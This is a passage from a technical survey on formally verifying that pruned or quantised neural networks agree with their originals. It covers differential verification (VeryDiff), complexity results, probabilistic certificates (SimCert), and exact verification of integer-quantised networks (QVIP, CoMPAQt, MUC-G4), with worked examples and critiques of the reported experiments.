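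Both networks use the same e's for the inputs, so the common part cancels when the program subtracts one formula from the other. In the example, 1.00e₁ − 0.98e₁ gives 0.02e₁ without any special rule. Subtraction gives a looser result after a ReLU, because a zonotope cannot represent the ReLU's bend exactly. The program encloses the bend in a sloping band and adds a new e for the position within the band. The original neuron becomes 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂, and the pruned one becomes 0.245 + 0.49e₁ + 0.245e₃. Since e₂ and e₃ are separate, they do not cancel, and subtraction allows any difference from −0.50 to 0.51. VeryDiff's rule for differences instead turns 0.02e₁ into 0.01e₁ + 0.01e₄, which stays between −0.02 and 0.02.

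If the final bounds are too loose, VeryDiff halves the input region and tries each half. To choose which input to split, it estimates how much each input affects the bounds, both directly and through the ReLUs that might stop switching. In the example, splitting the region at zero makes the bounds exact. When x is positive, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and the difference is 0.02x. When x is negative, both outputs are zero.

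The process ends when the program has proved every piece, found an input on which the property fails, or run out of time. It is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true of the networks as modelled. It is not guaranteed to be complete, because it splits only the inputs, not individual ReLUs, so some cases might stay undecided however long it runs. Teuber and colleagues also acknowledge that neither their tool nor competing tools fully account for floating-point rounding. They therefore excluded quantised networks from their experiments, since these need a verifier that models the integer arithmetic.

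### Why equivalence is hard to prove

Splitting can produce exponentially many pieces, and complexity theory suggests that no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. To show that two ReLU networks are not equivalent, it is enough to list which ReLUs are on and which are off at an input where the networks disagree. Both networks are linear once that pattern is fixed, so linear programming can quickly find the disagreement. Deciding whether a disagreement exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether the networks are equivalent is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. Nobody knows of a kind of short proof that exists for every equivalent pair, and two networks with 250 ReLUs each have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combined on-off patterns.

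Equivalence is also coNP-complete, which means that every other problem in coNP can be translated into it. Teuber and colleagues prove this for top-1 equivalence by starting from logical formulas made of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", which must all be true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a small network can evaluate the parts:

not a = 1 − a

a or b or c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

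The second formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. The n clauses add up to n only if every clause is true. Extra neurons handle inputs between 0 and 1.

The proof then sets up one classifier that always chooses class 1 and another that chooses class 2 on inputs that satisfy the formula and class 1 on all others. The two are equivalent exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, so a fast equivalence checker would also be a fast solver for all such formulas. Most computer scientists doubt that such a solver exists. A 2021 proof had already established the same result for ε-equivalence.

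These results concern the worst case. The two classifiers in the proof have almost nothing in common, whereas a lightly pruned network has nearly the same weights as its original. Differential verification uses this similarity.

### Agreement on the class

Tracking differences helps much less with top-1 equivalence. Under the margin rule, the pruned network must choose the same class as the original if the original's margin is more than twice the largest change in any score. But top-1 equivalence must also hold on inputs where the original's margin is close to zero, and there a difference of 0.02 could change the class just as a difference of 1.98 could.

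Teuber and colleagues conclude that this is a limitation of differential verification in general, whatever shapes it uses for its bounds. That is slightly too strong, because a tight bound on the difference does guarantee the pruned network's class throughout a region where the original's margin provably stays above 0.5. But bounds computed on the pruned network alone would usually be enough there, because the two networks are so similar.

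On 2,400 queries about pruned and retrained digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved top-1 equivalence 1,433 times without tracking differences and 1,401 times with tracking. The typical query took about 25% longer with tracking, which left less time for splitting.

They therefore propose a property that sets the undecided inputs aside. Two networks are δ-top-1 equivalent if the pruned one chooses the same class wherever the original's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here is the probability that the softmax function assigns to the top class, where the probability of class i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes, and the z's are the scores. If class i has a probability of at least δ, any rival j has at most 1 − δ, so

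e^(zᵢ) / e^(zⱼ) ≥ δ / (1 − δ), and therefore zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

A confidence of 0.9 implies a margin of at least ln 9, or about 2.20. The pruned network must agree with the original as long as pruning changes no score by more than 1.09.

VeryDiff checks the condition on margins because that condition is linear. With two classes it is equivalent to the condition on confidence, but with more classes it is looser. If one of five classes leads each of the others by 2.20, its probability could be as low as 9/13, or 69%. The proof then covers more inputs than necessary, and some apparent counterexamples are inputs on which the original network was less confident than δ.

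The property makes it possible to prove useful results about large regions instead of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. However, it doesn't test whether the original network's confident predictions are correct, so a pruned network that satisfies it must repeat the original's confident mistakes. If δ is very high, the property may also apply to so few inputs that proving it establishes little.

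### Aircraft, digits and particle jets

ACAS Xu, a common test case for verifiers, is a set of 45 networks that advise on avoiding mid-air collisions. Each has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible advisories. Li and colleagues give the size as six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, while Teuber and colleagues list five layers of 50. The small number of inputs makes ACAS Xu well suited to methods that split the input region.

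The table shows VeryDiff's results with difference tracking. Each query combines a pair of networks, an input region and a property, and had a time limit of two minutes, or ten for the particle jets.

| Networks | Hidden layers | Property | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5% to 30% of neurons pruned | 5 of 50 | ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 (49%) | 153 (50%) |
| MNIST, 5% of neurons pruned | 2 of 100 | ε = 1 | 701 | 352 (50%) | 62 (9%) |
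| MNIST, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained | 2 of 100 up to 3 of 1,024 | ε = 1 | 3,200 | 484 (15%) | 310 (10%) |
| Particle jets, 10% to 50% of neurons pruned, then retrained | 2 of 20 up to 2 of 80, and 4 of 20 | δ-top-1 | 1,600 | 77 (5%) | 1,427 (89%) |

On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff proved or refuted all but three queries. The next-best tool, the general verifier α,β-CROWN, proved 121 and refuted 150. It normally checks one network at a time, so Teuber and colleagues joined each pair into a single network that computes the difference between their outputs. On the queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast. The comparison somewhat favours VeryDiff, because α,β-CROWN can use GPUs but ran on a single CPU thread.

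With difference tracking switched off, VeryDiff still proved 149 of the ACAS Xu queries and refuted 152, and the typical query took less time. Its advantage over the other tools must therefore come mostly from its zonotopes and the way it splits the inputs.

With 784 inputs, splitting is much less effective and tracking matters far more. The digit queries covered changes of 3 to 6 grey levels to every pixel of 100 images, or arbitrary changes to between 15 and 24 chosen pixels. On the lightly pruned MNIST network, VeryDiff proved 352 queries with tracking and 23 without. α,β-CROWN proved 175 but found more counterexamples than VeryDiff (110 against 62), probably because it starts with an adversarial attack. Teuber and colleagues report that VeryDiff had a median speedup of 517 times over α,β-CROWN, but warn that this may be exaggerated because α,β-CROWN spent most of its time refining bounds.

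VeryDiff's gain over earlier differential verification is smaller. NeuroDiff, the successor to ReluDiff, checks a weaker property that usually covers only the score of the predicted class. Of 1,089 digit queries about this property, VeryDiff proved 457 and NeuroDiff proved 410.

The retrained digit classifiers are closer to what developers deploy, but their equivalence is much harder to prove. After losing 51% of its weights, the smallest network scored 96.45% on the test images, compared with 96.54% before, so the two are hard to distinguish by accuracy. Across all the retrained versions, VeryDiff proved only 15% of the ε-equivalence queries and left 75% undecided. It did better on top-1 equivalence, which allows a network's scores to shift by more than 1 as long as its answer stays the same. It proved about 60% of those queries, on a similar but smaller set.

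The particle-jet classifiers come from work for the Large Hadron Collider, where hardware must decide within strict time limits which collisions to record. Each network uses 16 measurements to classify a jet, a narrow spray of particles, as one of five types. The queries used boxes extending from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations in every measurement, with δ from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

Some of the 1,427 refutations are unsurprising, because 17 of the 40 pruned networks had lost at least 18 points of accuracy. The other 23 had lost at most 1.1 points. There were 40 queries per network, so even if every query about the first 17 was refuted, at least 747 of the 920 queries about the other 23 were also refuted, which is more than four-fifths. In each refuted query, the pruned network disagreed with the original on some input where the original was at least as confident as the query required. The counterexamples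 may combine measurements that no real collision would produce, so they don't show how often the networks would disagree in use.

VeryDiff proved 77 of these queries, compared with 73 for the version without tracking and 18 for α,β-CROWN. Tracking helped most at moderate values of δ, which are the useful ones. For one network with two layers of 20 neurons, VeryDiff with tracking took 300 seconds to prove agreement wherever the original was at least 90% confident. Without tracking, it timed out after ten minutes, having covered 19% of the region.

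In tests on classifiers for two varieties of rice, tracking gave the largest speedups when the total difference between the weights was small. Heavier pruning, further training and extra layers all increase this total, and the speedup shrank in networks with four hidden layers. Teuber and colleagues suggest that developers who plan to verify equivalence should make their networks wider rather than deeper.

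### Relative safety margins

ε-equivalence treats a rise and a fall in a score alike, although a developer may care only whether compression has weakened the right answer. Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins*, compare how strongly two networks favour the correct class. For a correct class i and a rival j, a network's safety margin is the probability it gives to i divided by the probability it gives to j. The relative safety margin is the first network's safety margin divided by the second's. Its logarithm needs only the scores:

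[fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)] − [gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x)].

If f scores the two classes 3.0 and 1.0, and g scores them 2.5 and 1.0, then f's lead is 2.0, g's lead is 1.5, and the difference is 0.5. If this difference stays positive for every rival class throughout a neighbourhood, f gives the right answer everywhere that g does. The difference also gives a one-sided version of the margin rule. If f's lead over each rival is always above 0.5, and g's lead is never more than 0.5 smaller than f's, then g also chooses the right class.

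Baninajjar and colleagues bound this quantity with a single linear program in which both networks receive the same unknown input. This produced tighter bounds than analysing the networks separately, for the same reason as in the example of 1.00x and 0.98x. A typical image took about 15 seconds on digit classifiers with seven layers of 200 neurons.

As magnitude pruning removed more weights, the original network provably had the larger margin more often. Most quantised networks also had smaller margins than their originals, though the 16-bit floating-point version had larger ones on MNIST, as did the 8-bit integer version on CIFAR-10. Margins shrank similarly when networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats were pruned and quantised. Baninajjar and colleagues present these results as a rebuttal to studies, including Jordao and Pedrini's, that found compressed networks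 at least as robust as the originals.

But a smaller margin need not mean less robustness. Halving all of a network's scores halves every margin but changes no answers, so the network withstands the same perturbations. Compression can change the scale of the scores as well as the decision boundary, and relative margins do not separate the two effects. A change of scale might also explain why distilled networks often had larger margins than the networks they were distilled from.

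Relative margins can still reveal differences between networks that a robustness proof misses. Baninajjar and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with two adversarially trained ones. At a radius of 0.001, all three had a certified accuracy of 100%, but there was no image on which the ordinary network provably had the larger margins. At a radius of 0.01, certified accuracy was 89% for the ordinary network and 99% for the other two.

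### Certifying a share of the inputs

A proof of ε-equivalence fails if a single input in the region breaks the limit. Li and colleagues consider this too strict for many applications, and their tool, SimCert, certifies a proportion instead. Two networks pass if

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε on at least a share γ of the region's volume.

Volume means length for one input and area for two. γ is also the probability of staying within the limit if every point in the region is equally likely. Unlike the 3/n bound, which comes from running the networks on a sample, γ comes from analysing the networks themselves.

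SimCert tracks the difference through the layers much as NeuroDiff does. Pruning a whole neuron leaves matching layers of the two networks with different widths, so SimCert puts the neuron back with its output fixed at zero. Suppose the activations in one layer of the original are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7, and pruning removes the third neuron. The padded network has 0.2, 1.5 and 0, so the difference is 0.7 at the third position and zero elsewhere. If the next layer multiplies that position by 0.1, the difference there becomes 0.07. VeryDiff had already used rows of zeros for the same purpose, although Li and colleagues present zero-padding as a solution to a problem that existing differential verifiers could not handle.

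The result is a pair of linear functions of the input, one never above the true difference and the other never below it. SimCert then has to bound how often either function goes beyond ε. An earlier framework for single networks, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality for this kind of step. If Z is a random quantity that varies over a range of width K, then

Pr[Z − E[Z] ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2t² / K²).

This uses only the width of the range. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of the variance σ² and the largest deviation from the mean, M:

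Pr[Z − E[Z] ≥ t] ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

Li and colleagues expect this to be tighter because the difference between a network and its compressed version usually varies little.

They illustrate it with one input, x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the limit is ε = 0.5. The lower function has a mean of −0.45, so it has to fall by 0.05 to break the limit. Its variance is 0.09²/3 = 0.0027 and its largest deviation is 0.09, so Bernstein's inequality gives

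exp(−0.05² / (0.0054 + 0.003)) = 0.743.

The inequality therefore cannot rule out that the difference falls below −0.5 on 74.3% of inputs. The table adds the inequality for the other side and compares both with a direct calculation from the same two functions.

| Method | Share above 0.5, at most | Share below −0.5, at most | Guaranteed share within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.4% | 85.7% | 0.139 |
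| Bernstein | 2.1% | 74.3% | 0.236 |
| Direct calculation | 0% | 22.2% | 0.778 |

The upper function never exceeds 0.43, so it stays below the limit of 0.5. The lower function falls below −0.5 only when x is less than −5/9, which is two-ninths of the range. Direct calculation therefore shows that the networks agree to within 0.5 on at least seven-ninths of the inputs, more than three times the share that Bernstein's inequality guarantees.

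In this example, the choice between the two inequalities matters much less than the decision to use a general inequality instead of calculating directly. Bernstein's inequality even gives the worse bound on the upper side. Direct calculation takes more work with hundreds of inputs, but a computer can still approximate the distribution of a weighted sum of independent inputs, so some of the looseness in SimCert's bounds looks avoidable.

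In the experiments, Bernstein's inequality gave a narrower range of possible shares than Hoeffding's on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, most clearly at the tightest limit, ε = 0.01. For a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 15 input pixels allowed to vary, it raised the radius certified for 99.99% of the volume from 0.021 to 0.032.

Li and colleagues also pruned a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons and varied 30 randomly chosen pixels. The table compares the radius at which NeuroDiff could prove ε-equivalence for every input with the radii certified for 99.99% of the volume.

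| Share pruned | ε | Every input | 99.99%, Hoeffding | 99.99%, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Giving up 0.01% of the volume increased the radius by 9% to 20%. Because the limit ε is looser at higher pruning ratios, the rows do not show how pruning itself affects agreement.

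### Whether worst-case proof is too strict

Li and colleagues make a reasonable case for measuring the proportion of inputs on which a network breaks the limit. Under a pass-or-fail test, a developer might have to discard an efficient network because of one very unusual input. Such a test also gives the same result for a network that breaks the limit on 0.5% of inputs as for one that breaks it on 10%.

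However, their own results suggest that the stricter standard reduces the certified radius only a little. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the proof for every input reached 83% to 92% of the radius that SimCert certified.

The more serious objection is that the certificate measures agreement by share of input volume, which can differ from the share of inputs a network will receive in use. ACAS Xu has five inputs. A region that spans 15% of each input's range fills only 0.15⁵, or 0.008%, of the total volume, so two networks could disagree throughout it and still pass a 99.99% threshold. If that region contained close encounters with another aircraft, the certificate would not cover the cases that matter most.

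With more inputs, the excluded part can be a wide box around the centre. If 30 inputs vary around a real image, the inner box with 73% of the full radius holds 0.73³⁰ of the volume, which is also about 0.008%. The definition would therefore allow the networks to disagree on the image itself and everything near it, as long as they agreed in the outer shell. A proportion alone would not rule this out, but NeuroDiff's proofs do for the CIFAR-10 networks, because they cover every input out to at least 83% of the radius.

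A proportion, like a bound from sampling, does not protect against an adversary who searches for the exceptions. It is better suited to random disturbances, such as sensor noise, and to ranking compressed versions of one network. The noise must still resemble the distribution used in the calculation, which treats the inputs as independent.

A verifier that splits the input region can also give a worst-case proof for part of the region if it runs out of time. When VeryDiff without tracking timed out on the particle-jet network, it had covered 19% of the region, in boxes with known boundaries. Within those boxes, the two networks agreed on every input where the original was confident enough. Because the boundaries are known, a developer could use the pruned network inside the boxes and the original elsewhere.

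## Proving properties of the quantised network that is deployed

The quantised digit classifiers showed that a proof that assumes real arithmetic can fail for the rounded arithmetic that a device runs. Researchers can now prove properties of the rounded arithmetic for quantised classifiers with around a hundred neurons. In some cases they can also prove that a quantised network agrees with its original on every input where the margin is large enough, rather than only in small neighbourhoods. These proofs still leave out part of what the hardware does.

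### Real numbers, floating point and integers

The same weights define several functions, depending on the arithmetic used. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish the idealised network, which computes with real numbers, from its 32-bit floating-point and fixed-point versions. Most verifiers analyse the idealised network, on the assumption that floating-point rounding is too small to matter.

A proof about a network in real arithmetic can be wrong for the program that runs it, because floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits (24 binary digits in the 32-bit format). Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, class A's score is 100 + 0.6 − 100, and class B's score is 0.8. In real arithmetic, A scores 0.6, which proves that B wins. A program that calculates from left to right rounds 100.6 to 101, so A scores 1 and wins. A program that subtracts the 100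 before adding the 0.6 gives A a score of 0.6, and B wins as proved.

With 24 binary digits the rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the network's answer only on inputs where the margin is also tiny. An attacker can search for such inputs, as Jia and Rinard did with a network that was provably robust in real arithmetic.

Rounding to 8 bits is far coarser than floating-point rounding. But unlike floating-point addition, integer addition is exact as long as the result fits in the available bits, so the order of the additions makes no difference. A proof that models the integers correctly therefore holds for every order in which a chip might add them.

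### One quantised neuron in bits

In the fixed-point arithmetic that Henzinger and colleagues verify, a neuron with integer inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

t = floor(s / 2ʰ)

y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, t)).

The first line is the weighted sum, the second drops the last h bits, and the third limits the output to N bits. Suppose the weights are 6 and −5, the bias is 5, h is 2 and N is 4. For the inputs 7 and 4, the sum is 42 − 20 + 5 = 27, or 011011 in binary. Dropping the last two bits leaves 0110, so the output is 6. Real arithmetic would give 6.75, and rounding to the nearest integer would give 7. (The paper's text describes this step as rounding to the nearest value, but its formula rounds down.)

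A bit-vector encoding represents each unknown input as a string of bits, and the multiplications, additions, shift and limits as formulas over those bits. The verifier adds the constraints on the inputs and the negation of the property it wants to prove, then passes all the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make them all true. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the property holds with all the rounding included.

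Suppose each input in the example can change by 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 9. The inputs 8 and 3 give the largest sum, 38. The quantised neuron then outputs 9, so it has the property. The real-valued neuron does not, because it outputs 38/4 = 9.5.

The bit strings inside the encoding are longer than the inputs. A sum of n products of k-bit numbers may need 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits, which is 23 for a 6-bit network with 784 inputs. Longer strings slow down solving, and Henzinger and colleagues cite a test in which removing the last bit of every variable halved the average solving time.

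### How hard exact verification is

For real-valued ReLU networks, verification is NP-complete when the property consists of linear inequalities. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verification is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger, but no one has proved this.

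The theorem holds even when the inputs are unrestricted, but it assumes that the property can combine equality with bitwise logical operations on the outputs, and that the problem's description gives the bit widths in binary. A width of 1,024 takes only 11 binary digits to write, so a short description can specify a network with very long numbers.

The proof uses these long numbers to store truth tables. An example is the statement "for every a there is a b different from a", where a and b are each 0 or 1. One part of the network always outputs 01, which lists the two values of a. Another part outputs a two-bit number taken from the input, which gives a choice of b for each value of a. The input 10 makes b equal to 1 when a is 0, and 0 when a is 1. The strings 01 and 10 differ in every position, so the statement is true. With k "for every" variables, the strings need 2ᵏ bits. Deciding whether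 such statements are true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so a fast verifier for these networks would solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

No deployed network uses numbers of exponential length. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, a counterexample is short and a computer can check it quickly by running the network, so finding one is again in NP. The theorem therefore does not explain why verifiers struggle with 8-bit networks. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that their logic can express more than the linear inequalities used in most verification tasks.

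They also give a more practical reason for the difficulty. An ordinary ReLU has two straight pieces, while the output of an 8-bit neuron is a staircase with 256 levels. The linear programming methods behind many real-valued verifiers work badly on such staircases.

### Faster exact proofs

Henzinger and colleagues sped up the bit-vector method by first computing the range of values each neuron can take, which let the solver skip impossible cases. They also used the ranges to shorten the bit strings, and replaced some multiplications with shifts.

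On a 6-bit digit classifier, the improved solver settled 94 of 99 images at a radius of two grey levels, up from 20, and 54 of 97 at four grey levels, up from 1. Almost all the gain came from eliminating impossible cases. Without that step, the solver settled 88 cases in total instead of 318, while leaving out either of the other two improvements reduced the total by only two or three.

*QVIP* replaces the bits with integer equations. Suppose a neuron can output 0, 1, 2 or 3, and z is its value before rounding. The encoding introduces four variables, v₀ to v₃, each of which is 0 or 1:

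v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 1

y = v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃

−Mv₀ + 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + 2.5v₃ ≤ z < 0.5v₀ + 1.5v₁ + 2.5v₂ + Mv₃

Here M is a very large number. If z is 1.7, the last line holds only when v₂ is 1, so y is 2. A 6-bit neuron needs 64 of these variables, but ranges can reduce this number here too. In the paper's worked example, one neuron can output only 0 to 8 within the region, so nine variables are enough.

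The table compares the two methods on 6-bit digit classifiers, with each method running on a single processor thread. It gives the share of images for which each method found a proof or a counterexample within two hours.

| Hidden layers | Radius 1, SMT | Radius 1, *QVIP* | Radius 4, SMT | Radius 4, *QVIP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 neurons | 100% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |
| 100 neurons | 83.7% | 100% | 0% | 80.8% |
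| 64 and 32 neurons | 42% | 98% | 0% | 20.4% |

Adding a second layer of 32 neurons made verification much harder than widening the first layer from 64 to 100 did. Henzinger and colleagues describe their test network as having hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, but the *QVIP* paper lists the network they supplied as having only the layer of 64. The success rates in the first row nearly match the ones they published, so their earlier results probably apply to the smaller network.

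*QVIP* can also handle changes of up to 30 grey levels. But no image was robust at that radius in the test of the smallest network, so *QVIP* produced counterexamples there instead of proofs.

### Comparing the two networks on every input

An exact robustness proof covers one neighbourhood of one quantised network. Proving that this network agrees with the original requires comparing the two. *QEBVerif* (2022) compares them by verifying bounds on the error that quantisation introduces. Such a bound corresponds to ε-equivalence, so by the margin rule both networks predict the same class wherever the margin is large enough.

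Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, search directly for the margin that is large enough. For each class c, their tool, CoMPAQt, computes

d(c) = the largest margin by which the quantised network chooses c on any input where the original chooses another class.

If the quantised network predicts c by a margin greater than d(c), the original must also predict c. The search covers every input whose values lie between 0 and 1, including inputs that do not resemble real data.

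They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that uses 4-bit numbers in steps of 1/15. When its second input is zero, class A's score is ReLU(0.9x − 0.63) and class B's is 0.01. Quantisation changes the weight from 0.9 to 14/15.

| x | A's score, original | Quantised x | A's score, quantised | Class, original | Class, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 11/15 | 0.054 → 1/15 | B | A |
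| 0.8 | 0.09 | 12/15 | 0.117 → 2/15 | A | A |

At input 0.7, the quantised network predicts A by a margin of about 0.057 although the original predicts B, so d(A) is at least 0.057. To find an upper limit on d(A), CoMPAQt propagates bounds on the rounding errors through both networks, much as differential verification does. Across all inputs, quantisation raises A's score by at most 0.17 and lowers B's by at most 0.06. The original must therefore agree whenever the quantised network predicts A by a margin of more than 0.23. This simple bound is too loose to certify the input 0.8, where the networks agree but the quantised margin is 0.12.

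CoMPAQt therefore uses these bounds as extra constraints in a more precise search. It encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and the others can take any value in a range. An exact encoding would need ten 0-or-1 variables for each 8-bit neuron. CoMPAQt needs only one or two, because it replaces the staircase with a band that extends half a step above and below the straight line. The band includes values that the neuron can't produce, so the computed d(c) may be too high but never too low. If the solver reaches its 1.5-hour limit, it still returns a valid upper bound.

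The constraints that link the two networks reduced the average bound from 5.54 to 0.23 for a 16-bit network that predicts whether credit-card customers will default.

The experiments covered small convolutional networks and networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, all quantised after training. The table gives the share of test inputs on which CoMPAQt certified agreement, followed by the share on which the two networks actually agreed.

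| Network | 8 bits | 12 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 layers of 50 | 64.1% / 98.7% | 96.3% / 99.9% | 99.7% / 99.99% |
| Credit default, 2 layers of 50 | 80.8% / 99.8% | 99.0% / 99.99% | 99.9% / 100% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 14.0% / 98.7% | 91.0% / 99.9% | 99.4% / 99.99% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 15.0% / 99.0% | 94.9% / 99.9% | 99.6% / 99.99% |

The 8-bit digit classifiers agreed with their originals on about 99% of the test images, but CoMPAQt could certify only about one image in seven. The approximations cause some of this gap, but some would remain even with an exact calculation, because a single threshold has to cover the worst disagreement on any possible image, and most possible images look like noise.

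Quantisation-aware training can narrow the gap. It raised the certified share of an 8-bit convolutional network for credit default from 75.3% to 95.5%.

### Using the guarantee at run time

A device can check the margin with almost no extra computation, since the network has already computed the scores. If the margin is too small, CoMPAQt runs a more precise version of the network. Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network chooses that class by a margin of 2. The 12-bit version would probably fail the check too, so CoMPAQt skips it and runs the 16-bit version. If that margin is also too small, CoMPAQt runs the original network. The final answer matches the original network's on every input.

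Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure the computation needed for a multiplication by the square of the number of bits, counting 32-bit floating point as 24 bits. By this measure, the credit-default network needed about 16% of the original network's computation when it started at 8 bits. The fully connected digit classifier needed 37% when it started at 8 bits and 31% when it started at 12, because so few images passed the 8-bit check. Adding snow, blur or noise to the images hardly changed the computation needed for the convolutional digit classifier.

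This measure leaves out memory. A device that stores the 8-, 12- and 16-bit versions separately, along with the original, needs 68 bits per weight instead of 32. The method therefore suits devices that need to save energy but have memory to spare.

For devices that can't store the more precise versions, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose a group of low-precision networks, each trained from a different random seed. If the first network's margin is too small, the device tries another. For a convolutional credit-default network, four 8-bit networks together certified 99.97% of test inputs, compared with 94.8% for the first alone.

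This guarantee is weaker than it appears from the percentages. The certificate shows that the second network agrees with its own full-precision version, not with the first network's. Two networks trained from different random seeds can disagree, so a certified answer can still differ from the one the developer wanted to preserve.

They also tested CoMPAQt, the method that raises precision, on aircraft collision avoidance. They trained five small classifiers, each with two layers of 25 neurons, to imitate the ACAS Xu networks, and ran 10,000 simulated encounters of 300 seconds each. CoMPAQt followed the original's flight path in every encounter with about a sixth of the computation for multiplication. Ordinary quantised networks did not follow it in every encounter, even at 16 bits.

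The paper gives the average difference in path as 72,104 feet at 8 bits and 1,295,527 feet at 4 bits, and describes the 8-bit paths as over 13 miles apart. These figures are probably sums over all 300 one-second steps, in which case the average separation at 8 bits was about 240 feet. They can't be distances between two aircraft positions, because even if the two versions flew in opposite directions, each would have to travel at nearly twice the speed of sound to be 1,295,527 feet apart after 300 seconds.

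A quantised network can also avoid a collision without following the original network's path. In the one encounter the paper shows in detail, the 8-bit networks produced a different path but kept the aircraft a safe distance apart, while the 4-bit networks brought them within 500 feet of each other.

### Reusing the original network's proof

A developer who has verified the original network may not have to start again after compressing it. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses the contradictions found in the first proof. Its solver assigns each ReLU a state, on or off, and checks whether that combination can occur when the input is within its limits and the property is violated. If it can't, the solver discards the states that aren't needed for the contradiction, leaving a minimal unsatisfiable core. The solver can then skip every other combination that contains this core.

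Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(0.5x − 0.1) and x lies between 1 and 2. Its sum is between 0.4 and 0.9, so the assumption that the neuron is off is contradictory by itself. If quantisation changes the weight to 0.4, the sum is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the assumption is still contradictory. If pruning removes the weight, the sum is −0.1 and the neuron is always off. The assumption is then no longer contradictory, so the solver cannot reuse the old core and has to examine combinations that it could previously skip.

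Li and Li measured how many cores remained valid after compression. For quantised ACAS Xu networks, at least 95% of the cores remained valid in about 94% of cases. For digit classifiers with 20% of their connections pruned, at least 80% remained valid in only 47% of cases, and at most 20% did in 17% of cases. Reusing the cores made verification 14.1 times as fast on average for the quantised networks and 9.2 times as fast for the pruned ones, although it made three of the pruned cases much slower.

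Their explanation is that quantisation mostly preserves which neurons are on or off, while pruning disrupts the relationships between them. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect, because the quantised networks had five inputs, the pruned ones had 784, and the properties also differed. Quantising and pruning the same networks would be a fairer test.

The speedups are also measured against Li and Li's own basic solver, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. More importantly, MUC-G4 represents quantisation as a small change to the weights and then computes with real numbers. It does not model the rounding of activations, so its proofs do not apply to an integer program that rounds them.

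### From the proof to the chip

CoMPAQt models the rounding of weights and activations, but it treats the original network as a function on real numbers. It also assumes the quantised network adds its products without further rounding. Its guarantee therefore has a small gap of the kind Jia and Rinard exploited.

A slightly higher threshold could close this gap. When a computer adds n products in any order in 32-bit floating point, the error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 784 products whose absolute values add up to 20, this is about 0.0009. CoMPAQt's average threshold for the 16-bit version of the fully connected digit classifier was 0.012, so adding this allowance would raise it only slightly. A full calculation would also have to track the errors through the later layers, which can enlarge them.

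The device may differ from the verified model in larger ways. Henzinger and colleagues' formula rounds down, while *QVIP* and CoMPAQt round to the nearest step, so a proof from one tool may not hold on a chip that uses the other rounding rule. Some chips also run certain operations at higher precision, as the device in Rehman and Shafique's EEG experiment did.

The verifier can introduce errors of its own. *QVIP* and CoMPAQt use Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in floating point and accepts solutions that violate the constraints by up to a small tolerance. An independent program could check Gurobi's results in exact arithmetic if Gurobi recorded enough of the steps behind them.

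A proof that covers the deployed network would have to start from the compiled program, with its number formats, rounding rules and limits. The manufacturer would have to guarantee that the chip follows them. Such a proof is more realistic for a network that uses only integers, because its results do not depend on the order of addition. For a floating-point network, the proof would have to allow for every order that the hardware might use.

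### The distance from language models

The largest network in the *QVIP* comparison has 79,510 weights and biases. Giacobbe and colleagues' convolutional digit classifier has more neurons, but their exact method worked on it only at 6 bits. Some of the language models in the experiments on refusals have 7 billion weights, which makes them nearly 90,000 times the size of the largest *QVIP* network.

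A language model's attention layers add a difficulty beyond its size. These tools rely on each neuron multiplying its inputs by fixed weights, which makes its sum a linear function of the previous layer. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, so the result is not linear. The linear constraints in *QVIP* and CoMPAQt can't represent such products directly, and approximating them would loosen the bounds further at every layer.

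## Compression methods that keep a guarantee by construction

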